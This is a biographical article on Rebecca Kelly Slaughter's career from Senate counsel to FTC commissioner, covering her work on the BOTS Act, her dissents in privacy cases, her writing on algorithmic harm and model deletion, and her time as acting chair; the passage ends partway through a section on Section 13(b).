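# Rebecca Kelly Slaughter: from Senate counsel to FTC commissioner

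## From Yale to the Senate and a seat on the FTC

Rebecca Kelly Slaughter is an American lawyer and a Democrat who sat on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law, from May 2018 until President Donald Trump fired her in March 2025. Before joining the FTC, she spent almost ten years on the staff of Senator Charles Schumer of New York. She was the FTC's acting chair for about five months in 2021. She also wrote and spoke about how algorithms can harm consumers. She sued over her dismissal, and on June 29, 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

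### The agency

Congress created the FTC in 1914 and put five commissioners in charge of it. Under the section of the U.S. Code headed *Federal Trade Commission established; membership; vacancies; seal*, the president appoints the commissioners with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. They serve staggered seven-year terms. Anyone who fills a seat partway through a term serves only the rest of it, and a commissioner whose term has expired stays on until a successor arrives.

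The president also picks the chair from among the commissioners. The commissioners chose their own chair until 1950, when a reorganization under President Truman gave the president that choice. It also gave the chair control over hiring, the division of work and spending, but left the other commissioners in charge of their own office staff. So the chair runs the agency from day to day, while the whole commission votes on the big decisions (whether to sue, settle or issue a rule). A commissioner from the party with fewer seats, known as a minority commissioner, can lose every vote, but she can still publish a signed dissenting statement explaining why she voted no.

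The same section of the Code allows the president to remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". It does not list these as the only grounds, but in 1935 the Supreme Court held in Humphrey's Executor that a president could fire an FTC commissioner only for those reasons. Lawyers call this for-cause removal protection. A president who merely disliked a commissioner's votes had to wait for the term to end. The protection lasted until the Court overruled the 1935 decision in Slaughter's own case.

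The FTC's broadest power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive business practices. The ban on unfair methods of competition covers much of the same conduct as antitrust law. Congress added the ban on unfair or deceptive practices in 1938. Roughly, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit to them or to competition outweighs. Neither test is limited to a particular industry or technology, so the agency can apply such an old statute to phone apps. One weakness of Section 5 is that a company usually pays no civil penalty for a first violation, whereas it can for breaking a specific FTC rule. Slaughter's best-documented work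 in the Senate made use of that difference.

### Yale, a prosecutor's office and a law firm

Most of the public record of Slaughter's early career comes from the questionnaire and résumé she gave the Senate Commerce Committee in 2023, when she was up for a second term. She studied at Yale College from 1999 to 2003 and graduated magna cum laude in anthropology, with a prize for excellence in the humanities. She then worked for a year as a paralegal in the appeals bureau of the Manhattan District Attorney's office.

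She entered Yale Law School in 2004 and finished in 2008, a year longer than the degree normally takes, because she worked for Schumer in the Senate from May 2005 to May 2006, first as a law clerk and then as a professional staff member. Back at Yale, she edited the *Yale Law Journal* in 2006–2007 and then joined its board, where she served on the committee for the journal's online companion, *The Pocket Part*. She was also head teaching assistant to Akhil Amar, a professor of constitutional law. Her only student publication was a note on a subject she did not pursue afterwards. "Defensive Shootings and Error Risk: A Collateral Cost of Changing Gun Laws" appeared in the *Yale Law & Policy Review* in 2008 under the name Rebecca Kelly.

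Slaughter spent less than a year in private practice. After a summer at the law firm Davis Polk & Wardwell in 2006 and another at Sidley Austin in 2007, she joined Sidley's Washington office as a litigation associate in September 2008. Her work there included research, memoranda, document review and witness preparation, some of it for a regulatory investigation of an accounting firm, as well as briefs for an international development organization. In May 2009 she went back to work for Schumer.

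Slaughter filled in the nominee's form herself, but it is fairly reliable on dates, titles and publications. The committee's staff compared her list of political donations with federal election records and asked about the gaps, and in September 2023 she sent a letter adding two donations to Joe Biden's 2020 campaign that she had left out. The form is a much weaker guide to how much she accomplished in each job, which matters most for her Senate years.

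### The Schumer years

She stayed for nearly nine years, as counsel from May 2009, senior counsel from June 2011 and chief counsel from June 2014 to April 2018. For most of that time Schumer was not yet the Democratic leader in the Senate, a post he took in January 2017. Her portfolio covered antitrust, privacy, consumer affairs, intellectual property, telecommunications and technology, along with national security, bankruptcy and nominations. She prepared bills, speeches and hearing questions, negotiated with other senators' offices, and dealt with the relevant agencies, including the FTC. As chief counsel she also managed what she described as a small team of attorneys, who handled matters within the Judiciary Committee's jurisdiction.

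Most of the projects on her résumé fall within or close to the FTC's jurisdiction. She worked on congressional reviews of American Airlines' merger with US Airways, Comcast's purchase of NBCUniversal, and AT&T's attempts to buy T-Mobile and Time Warner. She followed the FTC's investigation of Google and pushed the agency to look into the privacy policies of smart televisions and home DNA kits. She worked on the provision of the 2011 America Invents Act named for Schumer and the Republican Jon Kyl, which gave companies a cheaper way to challenge patents on business methods. She also lists net neutrality, the renewal of surveillance laws, the investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election, and every Supreme Court nomination from 2005 to 2017.

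The list is impressive, but nobody outside the office can tell how much of the work was hers. Aides draft and bargain over work that carries the senator's name, and a résumé doesn't separate Slaughter's share of the Schumer–Kyl provision from that of the two senators or their other staff. She describes her own role carefully. In *Response to Written Questions Submitted by Chairman John Thune*, she described her part in one of the projects, the antitrust section of "A Better Deal", as "substantive and technical advice". "A Better Deal" was the economic platform that congressional Democrats put forward in 2017.

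The evidence is better for one law, the BOTS Act, because a senator from the other party vouched for her. Ticket sellers usually limit how many seats one customer can buy. A ticket bot is software that gets around the limit, often by posing as many customers at once, so that a broker can buy a large block of seats and resell them at a markup. Schumer campaigned against the practice, using the musical *Hamilton* as his main example. In the Brooklyn Eagle's *Schumer announces bipartisan ‘BOTS Act’ just passed by Senate* (2016), he complained of bots that bought thousands of tickets in milliseconds.

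In July 2016 he introduced a bill with the Republicans Jerry Moran and Deb Fischer and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, according to Blumenthal's *Senate Approves Blumenthal Bill to Crack Down on Unfair Ticket Bots*. In September Moran, who chaired the subcommittee on consumer protection, held a hearing where Jeffrey Seller, the producer of *Hamilton*, testified alongside representatives of the ticket companies StubHub and Ticketfly. The Senate passed the bill on November 30 and the House on December 7, and President Obama signed it a week later.

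The U.S. Congress's *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016* bans bypassing a technical measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or the order of its queue. It also bans the sale of tickets obtained that way by anyone who took part in the scheme, could have controlled it, or "knew or should have known" about it. The last condition covers a broker who buys from a bot operator and asks no questions. The ban applies to events open to the public at venues that hold more than 200 people, and it exempts security research and software used to investigate violations.

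The enforcement clause reflects some knowledge of the FTC. Congress provided that a violation counts as a breach of an FTC rule, so the agency can seek civil penalties for a first offense and doesn't have to argue, case by case, that bots are unfair or deceptive under Section 5. State attorneys general can also sue, normally after giving the FTC ten days' notice, but they cannot open a case against a defendant the FTC is already pursuing under the law.

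Aides seldom appear in the public account of such a law. When Sen. Jerry Moran (2016) announced the signing, he thanked the president and his colleagues in Congress and named no staff. In April 2018, in a written question to Slaughter as a nominee, he called her work "critical to the development and progress of this law". Senators often praise nominees during confirmation, so "critical" may be slightly generous. Still, Moran was the bill's lead sponsor, had dealt with her directly, and had no party reason to build up Schumer's aide. His comment is the strongest outside testimony to her Senate work from that period, though it does not show which clauses she wrote.

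Moran also asked whether she would use the law if confirmed, and she promised to. In June 2019, Slaughter told an FTC workshop that the act was "particularly dear to my heart" and that enforcing it was the next challenge (*Opening Remarks of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter*, 2019). The agency did not bring its first cases until January 2021, more than four years after the signing, against three brokers that had allegedly bought more than 150,000 tickets from Ticketmaster. According to FKKS's *FTC Reaches Multi-Million Dollar Settlement with Ticket Brokers*, Slaughter, by then acting chair, issued a statement in support.

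The law has remained in use since she left. In July 2026 a Georgia broker agreed to pay the FTC $300,000, as Sicurella reported in *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica* (2026). In October the Justice Department sued another broker, accusing it of buying more than 18 million tickets and making $120 million by reselling them, according to WSOC-TV's *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes* (2026). If that accusation is even roughly right, the law has not ended the practice in its ten years.

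### A Democrat nominated by President Trump

By early 2018 the FTC was down to two commissioners, both holdovers from the Obama years. Trump could not fill it with Republicans alone because of the three-seat limit. The statute lets the president choose the other members, but since the Clinton administration, as Next TV reported in *Senate Commerce Schedules Vote on FTC Nominee Slaughter*, presidents have deferred to the other party's leader on the seats their own party cannot hold. In 2018 that leader was Schumer, who put forward Slaughter, his chief counsel. The White House announced that Trump would nominate her for the remainder of a seven-year term that had begun in September 2015 and would end on September 25, 2022.

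Slaughter appeared before the Commerce Committee on April 11, 2018, with two nominees to the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railroads. Schumer came to speak for her. Railway Age, in *Rapid confirmation seen for STB nominees*, took this as good news for the two railroad nominees, both Republicans, because there had been speculation that Schumer would hold them up and now his own candidate needed a quick vote. In her opening remarks, *Statement of Rebecca Joy Kelly Slaughter* (2018), Slaughter thanked Schumer for recommending her and told the senators that new technology in fast-changing markets posed "new and daunting challenges" for enforcement.

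Technology companies were the obvious subject because the same committee had helped question Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of personal data a day earlier. The Intercept (2018) found that even Roy Blunt, a mainstream Republican, was worried about the platforms' market power. Slaughter told the committee that "Big isn't necessarily bad on its own," but that extreme concentration gives a company more opportunity to abuse its power, according to Bloomberg's *Trump FTC Pick Pledges to Monitor Tech Giants Amid Monopoly Fear* (2018). MLex's *FTC nominee Slaughter says US data privacy law should be ‘enforced’* (2018) reported that she also wanted data privacy law "enforced to its fullest extent", including against companies like Facebook.

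Senators followed up in writing. Dan Sullivan, a Republican from Alaska, noted that the four largest technology companies were together worth $2.8 trillion and asked whether they could ever be too big. Slaughter replied that legal action depends on whether a company won or kept its market share through anticompetitive conduct, and that size alone is not grounds for it. John Thune, the committee's Republican chairman, asked the more awkward question of why the Better Deal had singled out airlines, telecoms, beer, agriculture and eyeglasses for antitrust scrutiny, but not technology. She did not explain the omission, but answered that antitrust law exempts no industry and that some technology markets were concentrated enough to deserve a close look.

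Nominees write such answers to get confirmed, and several of Slaughter's do little more than promise to enforce existing law. Her reply to Blunt about data collection goes further, offering a view of how data markets work that she did not need to give to win votes. She wrote that control over data may matter to competition as well as to privacy, because citizens and their data "are often the product rather than the consumers".

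The Senate Commerce Committee approved Slaughter unanimously on April 25. Thune hoped that the full Senate would take up all five FTC nominees the following week, according to Benton's *Senate Commerce Committee OKs FTC Nominee Rebecca Slaughter* (2018), but the Senate confirmed them on April 26. Bartz, reporting for Reuters, described a unanimous voice vote. There was no roll call, so the record contains no count of senators for and against her.

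Slaughter took the oath on May 2, 2018. President Trump had appointed her, as the FTC (2018) noted in its announcement that day, and President Biden nominated her for a second term in February 2023. The Senate had confirmed enough people to fill all five seats for the first time in nearly three years, according to Hunton's *FTC Nominees Confirmed by Senate* (2018). Republicans held three of the seats, including that of the chairman, Joseph Simons. Slaughter began in the minority with the other Democrat, Rohit Chopra, a former official of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

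## Votes, dissents and writing on privacy and algorithms

Slaughter cast her first dissent two weeks after taking the oath. On May 16, 2018, the three Republican commissioners appointed Andrew Smith, a partner at the law firm Covington & Burling, to run the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, which handles the agency's privacy and fraud cases. Smith had done legal work for many companies, including Facebook and Equifax, which the FTC was investigating. He would have to stay out of matters involving them, and Slaughter objected that this would keep the bureau's director out of its biggest data cases. Chopra voted with her, and they lost 3–2. They later lost votes on Facebook, YouTube and Zoom by the same margin.

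Slaughter was on the losing side of these votes and had good reason to explain herself, so her statements give a full account of her reasoning. They cannot show whether any company behaved differently because of them.

### The Facebook settlement

In 2012 Facebook accepted an FTC order not to mislead users about their control over their information. Seven years later, after a yearlong investigation, the FTC accused the company of breaking that order through deceptive disclosures and settings. According to the FTC's July 2019 summary, these practices allowed Facebook to share users' personal information with apps that their friends had downloaded. In a related case, the FTC alleged that the data firm Cambridge Analytica and an app developer had harvested information from tens of millions of users for voter profiling. The Department of Justice (2019), which sued Facebook on the FTC's behalf,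 also accused the company of using phone numbers for advertising after people had supplied them to secure their accounts.

Facebook settled on July 24, 2019, agreeing to pay $5 billion, the largest privacy penalty in the world at the time, and to follow a new 20-year order. The order created an independent privacy committee on the company's board. Mark Zuckerberg had to certify every quarter that Facebook was complying with its privacy program, and a false certification exposed him to civil and criminal penalties. An outside assessor had to test the program by gathering facts directly, instead of relying mainly on management's word, and report to the board committee. The order also set new requirements for facial recognition, data security and the oversight of app developers.

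The three Republicans thought the Facebook settlement gave them more than a court was likely to. The chairman, Joseph Simons, called the penalty remarkable "given the FTC's limited authority", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Historic Facebook Settlement Criticized for Ineffectiveness; FTC Calls For Federal Privacy Law* (2019). Wilson (2019), in *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, stressed that the settlement protected users immediately and would deter other companies. A trial could have taken years, and Facebook would have operated under the old order in the meantime.

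Slaughter wanted to sue both Facebook and Zuckerberg. She doubted that the settlement would have "a meaningful disciplining effect" on the company, in a passage quoted by the conservative site NewsBusters in *FTC Commissioner Wants to Take Zuckerberg to Court* (2019). She mainly objected that the order set up committees, certificates and audits but placed no real limits on what data Facebook could collect or how it could use them. She also thought the settlement released the company from too much liability for its past conduct. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019), Chopra went further and called the violations a direct result of Facebook's business model, which depends on tracking people's behavior to sell advertising.

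The penalty was enormous by FTC standards but came to about one month of Facebook's revenue. MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine, we should have taken Facebook to court* pointed out that Facebook's share price rose when news of the fine leaked. That is weak evidence for Slaughter's view, because investors may have been glad that the uncertainty was over. The article also wrongly described Facebook's accompanying promises as not legally binding, when they were part of an enforceable order. Even Slaughter, in her dissent, called the order exceptional, as the law firm Kelley Drye (2019) noted.

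Her criticism of the terms is stronger than her case for a trial. Anyone can see from the order how much of it concerns procedure, but she could only guess that a judge would have imposed tougher limits on Facebook or held Zuckerberg personally liable, and the majority was entitled to guess differently.

### YouTube and Zoom

Slaughter had the same worry about deterrence six weeks later, when the FTC and New York settled with Google and its subsidiary YouTube for $170 million. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires services aimed at children to get verifiable parental consent before collecting personal information from anyone under 13, including the identifiers used to track a child online for targeted advertising. The FTC alleged that YouTube had collected such data without consent. Under the settlement, uploaders must mark whether their videos are directed at children,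 and YouTube does not run targeted ads on those that are.

The order's weak point was that it relied on uploaders to classify their own videos. Targeted advertising pays better than other advertising, so both YouTube and its creators would profit from a wrong label. Slaughter wrote that the order "looks like a fence but one with only three sides". She wanted YouTube to commit to checking the labels, perhaps with software, and to turning off targeted ads on any video a creator had mislabeled. YouTube later announced that it would use machine learning to look for mislabeled videos. Slaughter welcomed the idea but objected that the company could weaken or abandon the system at any time without the public finding out.

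In November 2020 the FTC settled with Zoom, whose video calls had become part of daily life during the pandemic. Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, which would have kept even Zoom from viewing a meeting, but it held the keys that gave it access. The settlement required a security program. Slaughter voted no because the settlement required no comparable privacy program and did nothing for customers who had relied on the false claim when they paid for the service. She dissented again in February 2021, when the FTC made the settlement final.

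### Algorithms and economic justice

These cases all concerned broken promises or missing consent, but Slaughter was also interested in harm that an algorithm could do even when a company had promised nothing. In *Algorithms and Economic Justice*, a lecture at the UCLA School of Law on January 24, 2020, Slaughter (2020) described what she called the "because AI" argument, in which people name the technology as though that settled whether a practice was beyond scrutiny or beyond redemption. She found this "pretty much never persuasive". Biased decisions and untested products are old problems that the FTC has long dealt with. She worried that algorithms could look neutral while both spreading a bias and hiding it.

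She expanded the lecture into an article of the same title, nearly 60 pages long, which appeared in August 2021 in a special issue of the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*. Janice Kopec, a lawyer in her office, and Mohamad Batal, a paralegal there, contributed to it. The Regulatory Review's *Algorithmic Decisions and Their Human Consequences* (2021) drew attention to its point that outsiders know little about how "black box" algorithms turn data into decisions. In *Algorithms and Economic Justice*, Slaughter, Kopec and Batal (2021) list six kinds of harm, two more than the lecture, and warn that the list is incomplete and that the categories overlap.

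Three of the harms come from bad design. An algorithm can learn from faulty inputs. Amazon trained a hiring tool on past résumés, most of them from men, and the tool learned to discriminate against women. Amazon's engineers could not correct this, and the company abandoned the tool before using it.

An algorithm can also draw faulty conclusions from accurate data. The article's example is software that supposedly reads people's emotions or character from their faces and voices. One company offered to use a 30-second video to rate job applicants on more than 60 traits, including how "adventurous" and "cultured" they were. Slaughter and her colleagues counter with a review of more than a thousand studies, which found that facial movements alone are a poor guide to what someone feels.

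They have better evidence for failure to test than for any other design flaw. An algorithm widely used in American health care chose chronically ill patients for extra help, using past spending to predict how much care they needed. White patients spend more on care than equally sick Black patients, so the algorithm favored them. Researchers estimated that this cut the number of Black patients chosen by more than half. They found the bias by comparing the algorithm's scores with how ill the patients actually were, which its manufacturer could have done years earlier. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to reduce the bias by 84 percent.

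The other harms can arise from sophisticated algorithms that work well. In proxy discrimination, apparently neutral information, such as a person's location or the pages she likes, stands in for race or sex. Researchers placed three job advertisements on Facebook and requested the same audience for each. The lumber advertisement reached an audience that was 90 percent male and 72 percent white. The audience for the cashier advertisement was 85 percent female, and the audience for the taxi advertisement was 75 percent Black. The experiment shows that Facebook's delivery was skewed even though the advertiser had not asked for it, but it does not identify which information served as the proxy.

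The scholar Shoshana Zuboff uses "surveillance capitalism" to mean the business of collecting data about people to hold their attention and make money from it. The article's main concern is how this affects children. It cites a study which found that YouTube's recommendations were likely to lead toddlers from harmless videos to disturbing ones.

Algorithms can also threaten competition by helping companies coordinate prices or work out how much each customer is willing to pay. The job-matching firm ZipRecruiter replaced a flat $99 fee with individual prices, based on a survey of its customers, and raised profits by 84 percent. This is an odd example of harm because, as the article acknowledges, most customers ended up paying less. A better example is a study in the footnotes of German markets with only two gasoline stations, where prices rose once both had adopted pricing algorithms.

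### What the law could do

Slaughter thought that the FTC could act on much of this without waiting for Congress. Section 5's ban on deception already covers a company that sells hiring software with claims it cannot support. The ban on unfair practices might apply to a company that secretly records people to train an algorithm, or one whose algorithm denies people opportunities because of their race. She conceded that unfairness was "an imperfect tool" against discrimination, because the FTC must show that the injury was not reasonably avoidable and not outweighed by benefits, which makes such cases harder to prove.

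Slaughter's most original proposal was that the FTC encourage lenders to test their credit algorithms for discrimination. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate, but the regulation under it generally stops them from recording a borrower's race or sex, except for mortgages. Without this information, a lender can hardly tell whether its algorithm is biased. Lenders may collect it to test themselves, but very few do, possibly because they fear creating evidence against themselves. Slaughter wanted the FTC to treat such tests as a sign of good faith and their absence as a sign of indifference.

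The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives a rejected applicant the right to see and dispute the information in her credit report. This helps her correct an error, but it does not tell her whether the lender is turning down other people like her. The FTC can look for such patterns by using its power to make companies answer questions without first suing them. In December 2020, Slaughter, Chopra and the Republican Christine Wilson jointly supported using this power to study nine social media and video companies.

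All these tools work after the fact or only gather information, so Slaughter also wanted a general rule on algorithms. The FTC can issue one under Section 18 of the FTC Act, but the procedure is slow and includes extra notice to the public and Congress, and hearings on disputed facts. She suggested that the rule might require transparency, fairness and accountability. She also told her UCLA audience that "you can't have AI without IA," meaning impact assessments, and favored a bill that would make companies assess their automated systems for bias and correct what they found.

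### Deleting the model

Slaughter promoted algorithmic disgorgement harder than any other remedy. It requires a company to delete both the data involved in a violation and any model trained on that data. If a company trains a model on photographs, deleting the photographs doesn't remove what the model learned from them, so an order to delete only the data would leave the company with the most valuable product of its violation.

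The FTC used this remedy in January 2021 against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The agency alleged that the company had broken its promises about when it would apply facial recognition to users' pictures. Under the settlement, which all five commissioners supported, Everalbum had to delete the improperly obtained data and any facial recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos. The FTC's December 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica had included a similar requirement.

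On February 10, 2021, Slaughter, who had become acting chair three weeks earlier, told the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, that she wanted the agency to use this remedy more widely. She argued that a company that had obtained data illegally should give up the benefits as well as the data. Slaughter and colleagues summed up the intended message to other companies as "Not worth it." They based the FTC's authority on its general power to order relief that is reasonably tailored to a violation, and cited court decisions allowing orders broader than the unlawful conduct. But Everalbum had agreed to its order, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could impose one on a company that contested it.

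The remedy is easiest to apply when a company has built one product from one set of improperly obtained data. A large model may mix that data with a lot of lawfully obtained data, so deleting the whole model may be out of proportion to the offense. The legal scholar Tiffany Li warned in *Algorithmic Destruction* (2022) that the remedy could harm small companies in particular.

### The case against her approach

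The FTC took only a first step toward the rule Slaughter wanted. On August 11, 2022, the commission, by then led by Lina Khan with a Democratic majority, voted 3–2 to ask the public about "commercial surveillance" and data security. The notice contained 95 questions and no draft rule. The two Republicans, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, dissented.

Phillips argued that the notice would turn the FTC into a legislature, and that its questions were so broad that no company could tell which practices the agency considered illegal. Wilson feared that it would give members of Congress an excuse to abandon a bipartisan privacy bill. Slaughter replied in a statement that day that she wanted a federal privacy law too, but that the FTC had a duty to use its existing powers until Congress passed one. She argued that suing companies one at a time had not deterred them. A rule, she said, would tell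 them in advance what the law required and let the agency seek penalties for a first violation.

Slaughter answered the question of authority well in her 2021 article, where she argued that the FTC cannot use a rule to ban anything it could not already challenge under the FTC Act. The complaint about vagueness remains, because much then depends on what "unfair" means, as one of her own examples shows. Researchers found that face-to-face lenders charged Black and Latino borrowers 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more in interest on home-purchase mortgages, while online lenders' algorithms charged them 5.3 basis points more. An FTC lawyer could call the algorithms unfair because they discriminate, or beneficial to consumers because they discriminate less than people do, and Slaughter's theory does not settle which comparison the FTC should use.

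Slaughter was more candid than many regulators about how regulation can limit innovation. At UCLA she raised the possibility of banning some uses of AI, and accepted that a ban might prevent useful inventions and even some improvements in justice. "That can be the right thing to do," she said. But she gave no general test for when a ban is justified, and asked regulators to weigh each use in context.

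When President Trump fired her in March 2025, the FTC had not proposed a commercial surveillance rule and Congress had not passed the privacy bill.

### From Rite Aid to the 2026 policy statement

The agency applied several of the tools from her article to AI in those years, usually with her vote but without a separate statement. In May 2023, however, she wrote in support of a policy on biometric information, such as scans of faces and voices, which warned companies to assess the foreseeable harms before using it. In December 2023 she voted for a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The settlement banned the company from using the technology for security for five years and made it delete the images it had collected and the algorithms built from them. A month later she supported a study of the partnerships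 between large technology companies and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic.

In September 2024 all five commissioners supported a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like a human lawyer. They split 3–2 over Rytr, a writing assistant that could produce detailed customer reviews from very little information. Slaughter and the other Democrats treated it as a tool for fake reviews. The Republican Andrew Ferguson objected that the FTC was condemning a product because someone might use it for fraud, and that this would discourage honest developers. His objection is serious because the case did not depend on proof that anyone had posted a particular false review.

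Ferguson's view prevailed after he became chairman. In December 2025 the FTC canceled the Rytr order, citing the Trump administration's policy on AI. But the agency continued to bring cases about deceptive claims for AI products in 2025. The future of model deletion is less certain, because the FTC Act does not require it and the commissioners decide in each case whether to demand it. Republican votes for the Everalbum order suggest that support for model deletion need not be limited to Democrats.

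The same month, Trump ordered the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs". This order led to the agency's 2026 AI Policy Statement. In it, Trump argued that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers. On that theory, a state that makes a company correct a biased model could be making it deceive its customers. Slaughter had expected the states to lead where Congress did not, and in her article she cited an Illinois law on AI in job interviews as an example. A policy statement does not have the force of law, so the courts would have to decide whether the FTC Act overrides such laws.

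## Acting chair in 2021 and a second term in 2024

President Biden made Slaughter acting chair on January 21, 2021, the day after his inauguration. Simons left the agency at the end of the month, and the commission then had two Democrats, Slaughter and Chopra, and two Republicans, Phillips and Wilson. Slaughter led the commission until June 15.

As acting chair, Slaughter could set priorities, reorganize the staff and hire without a vote, although the other commissioners had to approve her choices to head the major bureaus. For lawsuits, settlements and rules, she needed the support of at least one Republican, because a tied vote fails. She lost a vote in the Zoom case in February 2021.

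The FTC's actions while Slaughter was acting chair are better evidence of her priorities than of her personal impact. She chose what to start and what to put to a vote, but career staff did most of the work, other commissioners voted on it, and later chairs decided how much of it to keep.

### Changes she could make alone

Her first notable act slowed mergers slightly. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies planning a large merger must report it to the government and usually wait 30 days before closing. If a deal raises no concerns, the agencies can end the wait early, a practice called early termination. On February 4, Slaughter suspended early termination with the Justice Department's support. The FTC cited the change of administration and a record number of filings, and said it expected the suspension to be brief. Slaughter said that during a pandemic "we will presume we need those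 30 days".

Both Republicans objected, Wilson through an aide. Phillips said timing is crucial in mergers, including for the small businesses involved in many of them, according to Communications Daily's *Phillips, Wilson Push Back on Slaughter’s Early Termination Suspension* (2021). The suspension delayed any one deal by at most a few weeks, but Phillips was right to call it indefinite. It lasted four years, until February 2025, mostly under Slaughter's successor.

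On March 16 Slaughter set up a working group to rethink the analysis of mergers between drug companies. The FTC had usually let these companies merge if they sold off the products on which they competed, and she had dissented from such settlements. Becker's Hospital Review's *FTC creates group to analyze pharmaceutical mergers* lists the Justice Department, state attorneys general and the competition authorities of Canada, the European Union and Britain among the group's members. Slaughter promised "an aggressive approach", and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *A Harder Pill to Swallow* predicted longer investigations and newer theories of harm.

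The working group led to a workshop in June 2022, where Slaughter gave a keynote. In May 2023 the FTC tried a newer theory when it sued to stop Amgen from buying Horizon Therapeutics. It argued that Amgen could use rebates on its own drugs to protect Horizon's, although the two companies' products hardly overlapped. The FTC settled that September and let the deal go through. The agency might have brought the case even without the working group.

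Slaughter's change with the clearest results was a rulemaking group, which she created in the general counsel's office on March 25. Until then, each bureau or division had managed its own rules, and most of the work was reviewing old ones. She chose Austin King, one of her advisers, to lead the group, according to Competition Policy International's *FTC Announces New Appointments to Agency Leadership Positions*. Slaughter thought the power to make rules against unfair or deceptive practices had "gotten a bad reputation for being too hard to use". She also wanted rules against unfair methods of competition, which the FTC had rarely tried to write.

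Kelly Armstrong, a Republican congressman from North Dakota, complained that the group would take authority from the agency's subject experts and economists. He compared the plan to the FTC's rulemaking in the 1970s, when the agency issued about a rule a month for over a year to try to remake whole industries.

In 2024 the FTC issued rules against fake reviews and against scammers who pose as businesses or government agencies, but its attempt at a competition rule failed. In January 2023 the agency proposed to ban most noncompete clauses, which stop workers from joining a rival employer, and Slaughter wrote in support. The FTC adopted the ban in April 2024, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down that August, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025.

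### Qualcomm and Illumina

Slaughter inherited a lawsuit against Qualcomm, which makes chips that connect phones to cellular networks. The FTC had sued in January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration, accusing the company of illegally protecting a monopoly. The FTC won at trial in May 2019, but three appeals judges reversed the decision in August 2020, and the full appeals court declined to rehear the case. Fortune's *U.S. abandons antitrust battle against Qualcomm* (2021) reported that the appeals judges considered Qualcomm's conduct aggressive but legal competition.

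The FTC's remaining option was the Supreme Court, but on March 29 Slaughter announced that the agency would not take the case there because of "significant headwinds", although she still thought the trial judge "entirely correct". She did not say what the headwinds were, but one was probably Wilson, who had publicly attacked the trial ruling in 2019. A tied commission could not have approved an appeal. A loss would also have turned one appeals court's view into a national precedent.

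The next day the FTC voted 4–0 to challenge Illumina's $7.1 billion deal to buy Grail, a company Illumina had founded and then spun off in 2016. Illumina makes machines that read DNA, and Grail was developing a blood test meant to detect up to 50 types of cancer before symptoms appear. The merger was vertical, meaning it joined a supplier to its customer. Such mergers are harder to challenge than mergers between rivals because no competitor disappears. Slaughter had given a speech called "Vertical is the New Horizontal" four days before the challenge.

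Grail's rivals needed Illumina's machines too, and the FTC argued that no other supplier was an adequate substitute. Once it owned Grail, Illumina could charge the rivals more, hold back their research or delay the licenses they needed. Even if another supplier appeared, the rivals would need years to switch, because they would have to redesign their tests and in some cases run new clinical trials.

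Slaughter needed only one Republican vote but tried to get both. In *Keynote Remarks*, a speech she gave after leaving the agency, Slaughter (2026) recalled that a voting deadline was close and that she "worked hard" to persuade Wilson and Phillips because she expected a unanimous challenge to do better in court. She reasoned that arguing with a skeptical colleague shows the staff which objections a judge may raise, and that a dissent can give the company arguments. In June 2021 an appeals court overturned an FTC decision against the retailer 1-800 Contacts, and Slaughter thinks Phillips's dissent in that case was very influential.

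The Illumina case took more than three years. In May 2021 the FTC dropped its federal lawsuit but continued the case before its own administrative law judge. Illumina completed the purchase in August, shortly before the trial opened, and the judge ruled for the company the following year. On appeal, the commissioners reversed that ruling in April 2023 and ordered Illumina to sell Grail. That vote was also 4–0, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FTC orders Illumina to divest cancer test maker*. Khan, who was chair by then, had worked to win Wilson's support, as Slaughter had two years earlier.

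Illumina's main defense was the Open Offer, a standard contract promising its US customers the same prices and access as Grail. In December 2023 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found substantial evidence that the merger would harm competition, but it still set aside the FTC's order. According to Justia's summary of *Illumina v. FTC* (2023), the court held that the FTC had wrongly required Illumina to show that the offer would remove all of the harm, when Illumina only had to show that the offer made the merger no longer likely to reduce competition substantially. The court sent the case back to the FTC, but two days later Illumina announced that it would give up Grail. It completed the separation on June 24, 2024 (Illumina, 2024).

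Slaughter says that the Fifth Circuit adopted much of Wilson's reasoning and that the case might have ended differently without Wilson's vote. That is plausible, but Slaughter was arguing for bipartisan commissions when she said it. Illumina also had another strong reason to give up the purchase, because the European Commission had ordered the company to unwind it in October 2023.

### The loss of Section 13(b)

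Her largest setback as acting chair came from the Supreme Court. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency ask a federal court for a "permanent injunction", an order to stop illegal conduct. For about 40 years the FTC had also used the section to make companies repay their customers or hand over their profits, and eight appeals courts had agreed that the agency could do so. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), Section 13(b) was the agency's main way of getting money for first-time violations.

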